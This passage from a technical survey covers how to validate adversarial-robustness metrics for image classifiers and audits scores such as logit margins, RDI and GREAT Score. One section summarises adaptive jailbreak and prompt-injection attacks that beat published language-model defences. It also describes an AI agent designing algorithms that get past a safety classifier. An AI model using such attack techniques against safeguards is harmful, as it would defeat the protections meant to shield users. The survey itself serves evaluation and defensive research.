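Yu and colleagues also present the score as a way to compare architectures, but their own results support this use less well. Among three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-18 was the most accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 43.1%, followed by DenseNet at 38.8% and ConvNet at 38.7%. However, ConvNet had the highest score, at 182.6, ahead of ResNet-18 at 162.7 and DenseNet at 142.4. An undefended ResNet-18 scores 67.9 in one comparison and 110.9 in another, and the paper does not explain the difference. On ImageNet, even an undefended model scores about 170,000, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

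### Logit margins

The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no gradients. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked when it can be used in place of the input margin, another name for minimum distortion. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin.

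They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a logit-margin cut-off to identify the breakable inputs at every budget. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every budget ε there is a cut-off λ such that an attacker can break an input within ε exactly when its logit margin is at most λ. This λ is the logit margin of the most robust breakable input. Conversely, if the two margins rank two inputs in opposite orders, then for an ε between their input margins, only one of them is breakable. The other has the smaller logit margin, so any cut-off that catches the breakable input also catches the other.

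Real models are margin-consistent only to a degree, which Ngnawé and colleagues measure with Kendall's τ. To compute τ, they take the share of input pairs that the two margins rank in the same order and subtract the share ranked in opposite orders. They tested 19 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. The highest τ was 0.86, which means that about 93% of pairs were in the same order, and τ was at least 0.68 for 30 of the 32.

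The other two models, both for CIFAR-10, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. A user who wants to catch 95% of the images that an attacker can break at 8/255 would also flag about 83% of the robust images on these two models, compared with between 12% and 33% on the 30 consistent models. One of the two has 63.9% robust accuracy, among the best in the group, so the problem isn't confined to weak models.

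Both exceptions came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly. That may explain the exceptions, but two models are little evidence, and an L2 model from one of the same methods had a correlation of 0.66. Still, the exceptions suggest that nobody should assume margin consistency for a new kind of training.

The reference distances came from one attack, FAB, run without a limit on distortion, so they are upper bounds on the input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had a FAB distance above 8/255 with accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring at 8/255, but it does not test distances elsewhere on the scale, which also enter the correlation. The check is also not independent of FAB, because AutoAttack includes a version of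 it. For a model that masks its gradients, the reference distances could be wrong.

Logit margins are not comparable across models, even when the correlation within each model is high. The cut-off that catches 95% of breakable images at 8/255 was 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 model and 11.04 on another, so a margin of 5 would be safe on the first and suspect on the second. Multiplying a model's logits by 100 changes its margins but not their order, so the score passes the rescaling test only when it ranks inputs within a model.

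To estimate a model's robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of images to choose a logit-margin cut-off for that model, then apply the cut-off to the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points on most CIFAR-10 models. A simpler estimate is the share of those 300 images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Near 50% robust accuracy, its average error would be about 2.3 points, so the gain from using logit margins may be small.

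For the two inconsistent models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the FAB distance from the model's internal features, using 5,000 training images, a fifth of them held back for validation. This raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The features evidently contained information that the logit margin had lost, but the new score depends on an attack for its training data.

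*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the method to classifying lung cancers from tissue images. It acknowledges, as Ngnawé and colleagues do, that ranking inputs is of little use on a model without adversarial training, because nearly every input is close to a decision boundary.

### Distances between classes in feature space

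A classifier's last layers usually place images of the same class close together. If the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, it seems reasonable that an attacker would have to push an image further to get it into the wrong one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, turned this idea into a score. For classes i and j,

ROBYᵢⱼ = Aᵢ + Aⱼ − Dᵢⱼ

where Aᵢ is the average distance of class i's images from their centre and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two centres. If each class were a circle with radius A, this would be positive when the circles overlapped. The final score is the average over all pairs of classes after rescaling, and a lower value is meant to indicate a more robust model.

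Chen and colleagues compared ROBY with the success rate of PGD on ten undefended architectures for each of three datasets. The linear correlation was between 0.89 and 0.98. In all six combinations of dataset and norm, ROBY ranked the ten models in the same order as PGD. ROBY took about 0.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 seconds for PGD.

PGD was the only attack in these tests, and its settings for CIFAR-10 look wrong. Chen and colleagues give a step size of 2 and a budget of 1.0. If both are in the same units, every L∞ step moves a pixel across the full allowed range or past its edge.

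The ROBY paper also gives scores for adversarially trained versions of the ten models, but no attack results for them. On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-101 scored 0.2088, better than nine of the ten adversarially trained models, even though L2 PGD had succeeded on 88% of its images. Adversarial training improved the ResNet-101's score only to 0.2061 and made MobileNetV2's slightly worse. Either adversarial training failed on almost every network, or ROBY does not measure what adversarial training changes.

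Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, trained their own models and got very different results, with ROBY no longer following attack success. On their six CIFAR-10 models, Kendall's τ between the two works out at about 0.07, which is almost no correlation. They attribute this to the rescaling, which sets the lowest value within each model to 0 and the highest to 1, so different models' scores are no longer on a common scale. If every pair of classes in a model moved apart by the same amount, the final score would not change.

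Song and colleagues proposed the Robustness Difference Index (RDI) instead:

RDI = (B − W) / max(B, W)

W is the average distance of images from the centre of their own class, and B is the average distance of the class centres from the centre of all classes. The classes are the ones the model predicts, not the true ones. If W is 2 and B is 5, RDI is 0.6. RDI ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value is meant to indicate more robustness. Multiplying all features by the same number leaves RDI unchanged.

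RDI is fast, averaging 4.43 seconds across six architectures and five datasets, compared with 133.39 seconds for PGD. It also avoids comparing every pair of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and therefore 19,900 pairs, and RDI took 9 seconds on it, while ROBY took 220.

### Auditing the evidence for RDI

The validation used six undefended models on each of four image datasets and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. RDI ranked the models in exactly the same order as their average attack success on all five, and on a speech dataset with five models. For six models, a random order would match perfectly only once in 720 tries, so this is not luck. What it means depends on the attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

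| Model | RDI | ROBY | PGD success | Square success | Mean of four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.395 | 0.439 | 90.6% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 82.1% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.442 | 0.506 | 79.7% | 83.9% | 81.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.445 | 0.489 | 78.3% | 82.9% | 79.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.475 | 0.440 | 76.2% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.485 | 0.413 | 72.7% | 78.8% | 74.8% |

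PGD had a budget of 0.1 per pixel but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so, leaving aside any random start, it could move a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget. It left these undefended models with 9% to 27% accuracy. The 30-step PGD of Yu and colleagues left undefended CIFAR-10 networks with 0.1% accuracy or less at 8/255, under a third of the budget here. The true robust accuracy of all six models at 0.1 is therefore probably close to zero, and the table mostly shows their accuracy against a short attack.

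In the table, Square beat PGD on every model, although it uses no gradients and ran for only 200 iterations. This is a warning sign, because it means PGD failed on some images that Square could break. The likely cause is the short PGD run rather than gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack also ran for only ten steps, far fewer than its inventors used.

Song and colleagues then average the four attacks' success rates instead of taking the worst case for each image. This makes every model look more robust, but it probably has little effect on how the models rank. Ranking them by Square alone, the strongest of the four attacks on all six models, swaps only the two DenseNets.

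On the harder datasets, clean accuracy ranks the models almost as RDI does. The order of the six models is the same on CIFAR-100, and only one pair is swapped on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be partly due to how attack success is defined. Song and colleagues define it as the fraction of attacked images that the model misclassifies, and do not say that they excluded images the model already got wrong. The CIFAR-100 AlexNet misclassified 35% of clean images, and all of those could count as successes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, clean accuracy does not predict the order, so RDI must be measuring something other than clean accuracy there.

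The main comparison includes no adversarially trained models. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues found that adversarial training raised RDI in almost every case, but they did not compare the new values with attack results. The study therefore gives much better evidence on whether RDI can compare undefended models, which all fail under a competent attack, than on whether it can compare defended ones, which is what most users need to know.

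RDI may also fail on some models, because training long after a network classifies every training image correctly can shrink the features of each class towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. In the extreme case W is zero and RDI reaches its maximum of 1, even if a tiny change in pixels would alter the network's answer. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that small deviations from the class centre contain the information about an image's distance from a change of answer, but in RDI they count only as a sign of weakness. One could test this by training an undefended network for much longer and checking whether RDI rises while robust accuracy stays at zero.

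### Neuron changes under random noise

*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes the neuron cover change rate, which measures how much a network's internal activity changes when its input changes. The evaluator records each neuron's output for an image, adds a little random noise to the image, records the outputs again and computes the L2 norm of the difference. A lower value is meant to indicate a more robust model.

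Pu and colleagues tested it on one undefended model and two adversarially trained models for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The undefended models had clearly higher change rates. On CIFAR-10, the change rate is more informative than accuracy under the same kind of noise, because noise lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 95.01% to 93.49%, while PGD lowered it to 0%.

But the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had 47.19% and 47.32% accuracy under PGD, the only attack in this comparison. Since these two of the three models are practically tied, the experiment only compares an undefended network with a defended one, and many scores could pass that test. A network trained on random noise would be a better test, such as the one in *PRBench* that resisted random changes but had no accuracy left under AutoAttack, because its neurons may be just as steady as those of an adversarially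 trained network.

The change rate also fails the rewriting test for ReLU networks, because doubling a layer's outputs makes that layer count for more in the score even when the next layer cancels the doubling.

### Scores from generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, make a stronger claim, that their score is a certified lower bound on a model's average minimum distortion under L2. They use a generative model, a network that produces new images of a requested class, so that the result doesn't depend on one test set. For each generated image they calculate

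g = √(π/2) · max(p_correct − p_wrong, 0)

where p_correct is the model's probability for the right class and p_wrong is its highest probability for any other class. GREAT Score is the average of g, usually over 500 images. It needs one pass per image and no gradients, and Li and colleagues measured it at 800 to 2,000 times the speed of AutoAttack. They could even apply it to six commercial face-recognition services that reveal only their output probabilities.

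The claim of a lower bound cannot be right as stated. Multiplying any network's logits by a very large number makes its softmax probabilities 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so g is √(π/2), or about 1.25, for every image it classifies correctly. The score is then about 1.25 times the network's accuracy on the generated images. One CIFAR-10 network in the CLEVER experiments had an average attack distortion of only 0.262. After this scaling, such a network's GREAT Score would exceed that distortion at any accuracy above 21%.

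The difficulty arises in the appendix, where Li and colleagues replace the local Lipschitz constant in the bound of Weng and colleagues with one that holds for a function averaged over Gaussian noise. GREAT Score, however, feeds the Gaussian noise into the image generator and does not average the classifier's outputs over noisy images. Randomized smoothing gets a valid guarantee from similar mathematics because the defender deploys the averaged classifier.

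The experiments did not reveal the problem because all 17 CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues chose from RobustBench had non-zero robust accuracy. An undefended model would have been a much harder test. The models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, well below the average Carlini–Wagner distortions of 1.08 to 1.94. For one of these models, g was also below the distance the attack found on each of 20 images.

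As a way to rank models, the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the positions of each model in two rankings:

| Comparison on the 17 CIFAR-10 models | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GREAT Score and RobustBench accuracy | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Calibration means running the Carlini–Wagner attack on the generated images and choosing the logit scale at which the GREAT Score ranking agrees best with the attack's distances. The search tries about 200,000 values on 17 models, and no other models are held out to test the result. The calibrated score is therefore an attack-based measure, and the better of the reported results are for this version. It does agree with RobustBench better than the raw Carlini–Wagner distances do, whose published averages give a correlation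 of about 0.75.

Without calibration, the correlation with RobustBench on ImageNet was 0.8, but only five models were compared. A random ordering of five models would correlate at least as strongly about 7% of the time.

The sampling guarantee is also weak. Li and colleagues prove that the average over n images is within e of the true average, with probability at least 1 − q, if n is at least 32 × 2.718 × ln(2/q) / e². With 500 images and 95% confidence, e is about 0.80, more than the whole range of scores in their experiment. A standard 95% interval for the same 500 images is much narrower, at most about ±0.055, because g lies between 0 and 1.25. That is enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not models next to each other in the ranking.

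### Which signals have a link to minimum distortion

Adding a term to any network's logits that is zero on every evaluation image but large a tiny distance away from each can make the network's minimum distortions arbitrarily small. Its logit margins, feature distances and GREAT Score all stay the same. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that a score calculated only from unaltered images needs further information about the network's behavior between those images to measure robustness.

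An advantage of these scores is that they don't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate them by hiding gradients. Goodfellow's rounding step, for example, would leave the scores almost unchanged.

| Signal | Link to minimum distortion | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction divergence | If the true maximum is small enough, no change within the budget can alter the answer | Proof that the search found the maximum |
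| Logit margin | Minimum distortion is at least the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant | The constant, which varies between models and between inputs |
| GREAT Score | The same, with probabilities instead of logits | A constant that is valid for the classifier |
| Neuron cover change rate | Reflects average sensitivity near the input | The worst direction, and the effect on the answer |
| ROBY and RDI | None, only correlation with attacks | How far the features move when pixels change |

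One can calculate how large the prediction divergence must be before the predicted class can change. In the example with probabilities of 2/11 for one class and 1/11 for each of the others, a wrong class can tie with the top class only if the divergence reaches about 0.015. If the maximum divergence for that image were lower, the predicted class could not change. Gradient ascent cannot establish this, because the value it finds may be below the maximum.

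The logit margin gives only a lower bound on an image's minimum distortion, so ranking images by margin may not rank them by robustness. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1, and one image has a minimum distortion of 1 and a margin of 0.9, while another has a minimum distortion of 2 and a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the second image is more robust despite its smaller margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency, where the two rankings agree, arises when the network stretches distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to a change of answer. Their measurements fit this explanation for most adversarially trained models, but margin consistency still has to be tested on each new model.

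ROBY and RDI could be linked to robustness if the evaluator also measured how far the features can move for a given change in pixels. This would require estimating the network's steepest slope around each image, which CLEVER's samples can miss.

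## Choosing the attacks and models for a validation test

Designers validate a robustness score by comparing it with the results of attacks on a set of models, and the outcome depends heavily on the choice of attacks and models. RDI, for example, ranked models in exactly the same order as the average of four attacks did, but the attacks were short and no model in the main comparison had a defence. The set of attacks used in the test, called the attack panel, should contain effective attacks that fail for different reasons when they do fail.

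### Why five versions of PGD are little better than one

Suppose a new score rates a model as robust, and the designer thinks the model is equally likely to be robust or fragile. Suppose also that 80% of fragile models with such a score mask their gradients, so every version of PGD fails on them. On the other 20%, each version fails independently with probability 0.1.

A fragile model then resists one PGD attack with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. A robust model always resists, so after one failed attack the probability that the model is robust is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82), or 55%. If five versions of PGD all fail, this probability is barely higher, because masking stops all of them together. The failure of an attack that doesn't use gradients raises it far more, even if that attack misses 30% of fragile models, as long as its misses are unrelated to PGD's.

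| Attacks that failed | Chance that a fragile model resists them all | Probability that the model is robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One PGD | 0.82 | 55% |
| Five versions of PGD | 0.80 | 56% |
| One PGD and one gradient-free attack | 0.25 | 80% |

Treating the five versions as independent would wrongly give 73%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one cause can stop several attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

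### A panel with different weaknesses

| Kind of attack | What it avoids relying on | What can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with cross-entropy | | Very large logits, flat or noisy gradients |
| PGD with a loss based on logits | Softmax probabilities | Flat or noisy gradients |
| Search for the nearest wrong answer, such as FAB | A fixed budget | Flat or noisy gradients |
| Search using output scores, such as Square or SPSA | Gradients | Randomness in the model, rounded or hidden scores |
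| Search using only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack | Gradients and scores | Randomness in the model, too few queries |
| Transfer from another model | The target's gradients | A source model too unlike the target |

AutoAttack's four components cover the first four rows, so a label-only attack and a transfer attack would be useful additions.

In a transfer attack, the evaluator finds adversarial examples on a source model and tries them on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source model as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If a defence adds layers to an ordinary network, the network without those layers is a good source. Examples that several source models misclassify with high confidence are more likely to transfer.

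A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network left the defended model's accuracy at 51% or more, but an attack on the whole defence reduced it to 1%.

A score for L∞ robustness needs a full panel of L∞ attacks, and a score that also covers L2 needs a second panel of L2 attacks, because attacks in one norm can't substitute for attacks in another. An adversarial example outside the stated budget doesn't show that the score was wrong.

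### Checking that an attack works

Carlini and colleagues list several checks, which the evaluator should repeat on every model, because an attack that works on one may fail on another:

- **Raise the budget.** Success must never fall, and it must reach 100% when the budget is unlimited.
- **Double the number of steps.** Success should hardly change. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
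- **Compare white-box and black-box attacks image by image.** A black-box attack should almost never break an image that the white-box attack missed.
- **Try random changes.** A few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images should not turn up adversarial examples that the other attacks missed.
- **Switch off any randomness in the model.** If the attack still fails, the attack itself needs fixing.

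Published evaluations still fail such checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence whose original evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a one-step attack. That evaluation also used several nearly identical attacks and no gradient-free ones. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the usual signs of masking as a conclusive test, although those signs do not cover every case. Gomes tested one model that shows the problem, trained normally except for a limit on the size of each weight update. The model passed the checks, since PGD beat both the one-step attack and the gradient-free SPSA, and unlimited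 PGD broke every image. But at 8/255, PGD left 11.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack left none.

### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues turned the common causes of failure into six indicators that a program can calculate while an attack runs:

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Usual repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Approximate the faulty layer |
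| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps supply at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
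| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the full defence | Include the full defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Silent success affected PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries at the time. In tests on 100 images per defence, repairing the attacks lowered accuracy sharply. Here are three of the defences, with two versions of APGD (the self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack) for comparison:

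| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | Repaired attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The original test of Ensemble Diversity used only ten steps, a problem that APGD solves by setting the step size automatically. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to an image switch units on and off and make the gradient nearly useless. Averaging the loss over many nearby images corrects for this, but APGD does not.

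An alarm can also be hard to interpret. Unlimited APGD failed on at least two of ten images for each of six further models, most of them from RobustBench, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. But when Gomes ran unlimited PGD on a CIFAR-10 model from one of the same papers, by Carmon and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every image. So the alarm may reflect how APGD behaves with a huge budget, and it does not show that the attack missed anything at 8/255.

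A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for one image at a time:

1. Sample random points well inside the budget around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the inner points perfectly from the edge points.
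3. Run the original attack on this two-class network. Each edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
4. Give random search the same number of tries. If it does about as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find the planted examples at least 95% of the time. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, all of which were broken by better attacks. For one defence, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

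The two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. In one, the attack worked but moved inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-class network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

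### Ranking attacks by the best known result

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image they took the smallest distortion that any attack had found, and used these distances to draw a best known accuracy curve. An attack's optimality on a model is

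(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's own accuracy curve and A* is the area under the best known curve. B is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded, which is clean accuracy times the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If B is 18, A* is 6 and A is 9, optimality is 9/12, or 75%.

The ranking shows that versions of the same attack can differ widely in strength. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its original code but 26% in the ART library. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. It still broke 98.8% of images when distortion was unlimited, so that check would hardly have revealed the problem. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, apparently because they used different losses.

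It is better to choose the best implementation of each kind of attack than the five highest-ranked attacks. The top five for L2 on CIFAR-10 all follow gradients and have similar scores, between 90.8% and 92.9%. Optimality also depends on the pool of attacks, as do the ratings of Scionis and colleagues. The overall ranking averages over models, so an attack that fails completely on one of the five CIFAR-10 models can still score up to 80%. The designer should therefore check the results for each model separately, especially any with masked gradients.

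### Why a new defence needs new attacks

Developers tune standard attacks on existing models, and a new defence may block those attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The evaluator therefore also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence. To build one, the evaluator studies how the defence works and chooses a loss that accounts for it.

Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that seven of nine defences relied on gradient masking, and they needed new techniques to attack them. They introduced backward pass differentiable approximation for layers without useful gradients. For randomised models, they averaged gradients over many random choices. When a defence ran a long optimisation before classifying, they rewrote the problem so that the gradient did not have to pass through the optimisation.

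By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all 13 of the defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for attack success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a successful attack. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations, but no single strategy worked on every defence.

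Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences for variety, so their result does not mean that every defence of the period was broken. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

Language models repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party redirects the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

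| Defence | Fixed set of attacks | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's own request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Attacks also succeeded more often when they used information about the defence. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed against 76% of attacks from an automated search that had no information about how MELON works, and against 95% when the search had that information.

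More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences, and they succeeded in every scenario tested. On a selected subset, the people collectively succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. The program therefore missed attacks that people could find, but this result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so their success rates don't provide a ranking of the defences to check a metric against.

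### Attacks designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can now do part of the work of developing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded "cannot be automated". The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, started with the code and results of more than 30 published attacks on language models. It repeatedly wrote a new attack algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next version.

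Two independent runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks messages for unsafe content. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best new algorithms succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, while the best published attack succeeded 47.5% of the time. In another experiment, the agent developed its attacks on three unrelated models, using random text as the target. The best of these attacks then succeeded on all 50 test cases against a 70-billion-parameter model with the MetaSecAlign defence, while the best published attack succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

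Most of the gains came from combining and tuning published ideas, and agents without the full library did much worse. The agents also improved general search algorithms, which is a different skill from working out how an unfamiliar defence works. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that second, harder skill on defences for image classifiers. One agent broke 75% of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. A panel of published attacks used to validate a metric can be much weaker than the attacks an agent could develop with fairly little effort.

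Every defence in a comparison needs to face the same adaptive effort. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, used GPT-5.4 to optimise a separate attack against each defence it compared. *RATION* (2026) allowed up to 200 attempts per task against its own defence but tested rival defences with ready-made attacks, and acknowledges that this may understate the rivals' weaknesses. In a validation test, uneven effort would make the models that were attacked less thoroughly look more robust, and the metric could be wrongly faulted for disagreeing with the attack results.

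### Choosing the models

The models should cover a wide range of robustness without falling into two separate groups. Suppose a test uses ten undefended models with robust accuracy between 0% and 5% and ten adversarially trained ones between 40% and 60%. A score that only detects adversarial training ranks all 100 pairs from different groups correctly. If it orders models within each group at random, it also gets about 45 of the 90 within-group pairs right, for a total of 145 out of 190 (76%). The designer should therefore also report agreement within each group and include models with accuracies between those of the two groups. Gomes filled part of the gap between the groups by penalising large gradients during training, which produced models with 4%, 6% and 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

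Architecture and training method should vary independently. If all the adversarially trained models are wide networks and all the undefended ones are narrow, a score could appear to measure robustness when it only measures width. Training each of three architectures in four ways (normally, with random noise, on one-step adversarial examples and on PGD examples) would give 12 models and make it possible to separate the two effects.

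The test also needs planted cases, models that the designer knows to have masked gradients. Gomes's results include several candidates, shown here with an adversarially trained model by Gowal and colleagues for comparison. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | One-step attack | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal and colleagues | 68.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
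| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Limited weight updates | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step training at 16/255, using the least likely class | 57.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Under PGD, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter rank above the model by Gowal and colleagues, but under AutoAttack they fall more than 20 points below it. A score that agrees with PGD here probably overestimates their robustness in the same way. The last two models are easier cases because they already look weak under PGD.

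AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the designer should also include the two kinds of test model described earlier: a broken network with an added layer that hides its gradients, and models with a narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Keeping some attacks and models unseen

A designer who tries many versions of a score will probably find one that fits the panel by luck. Six models form 15 pairs, and a random ordering gets at least 13 of them right with probability 20/720, or 2.8%. If the designer tries 50 unrelated versions, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.972⁵⁰, or about 76%. Real versions of a score resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but the designer rarely knows by how much. The same effect appeared in *Claudini* when published attacks were tuned automatically, with results that kept improving on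 the training targets but stalled on new ones.

The remedy is to set some attacks and models aside before development begins:

1. Divide the attacks by kind. Holding back a sixth version of PGD tests almost nothing, so hold back a whole kind, such as label-only or transfer attacks.
2. Divide the models by training method and architecture, and keep at least one planted case of a type that does not appear in development.
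3. Choose every setting of the score, including any scaling or cut-off, on the development half.
4. Fix the code, write down what result would count as failure, and run the held-out half once.

Gomes followed part of this plan with his measures of gradient masking, developing them on simple models and then applying them to published defences.

If the score fails the held-out test and the designer changes it in response, those attacks and models become development data, and the next version needs to be tested on new ones. At this stage it is also worth running an adaptive test, in which another team with full knowledge of how the score works tries to build a model that scores well but breaks easily.

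## Calculating agreement and interpreting disagreement

After running the attack panel, an evaluator has the metric's score and the result of every attack for each model and input. It makes sense to start with the one comparison that can prove the metric wrong and to calculate correlations afterwards, since they can only make the metric more or less credible.

### Checking for bound violations

If the designers present a score as a lower bound on minimum distortion, no attack should ever succeed at a smaller distance. For each input x, the evaluator takes the smallest distortion that any attack found and looks for cases where

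s(x) > smallest distortion found for x

Here s(x) is the metric's score. One valid counterexample disproves a bound that is claimed to be proven. For an estimated bound such as CLEVER, the evaluator should report how often violations occur and how large they are.

The score and the attack results must use the same norm and concern the same goal. If the score is for one particular wrong class, only examples that the model puts in that class can violate it. The examples can come from an attack built for any norm, because an image altered by an L∞ attack also has an L2 distance from the original.

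A weak attack can miss every violation of a lower bound. When Weng and colleagues tested Inception-v3, CLEVER's L2 score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on how they chose the target class. The score never exceeded the distance found by the iterative fast gradient sign method, whose L2 distortions for random targets were almost four times as large on average (2.261 against 0.595). An evaluator who ran only this weaker attack would have concluded that the bound held on every image.

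Rounding can also produce apparent violations. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool reporting a counterexample when two tools disagreed. If the network's output in the organisers' own run missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, that tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise a rival that had reported a proof. An evaluator can likewise list borderline examples separately. The competition also scored wrong answers much lower than missing ones, giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer.

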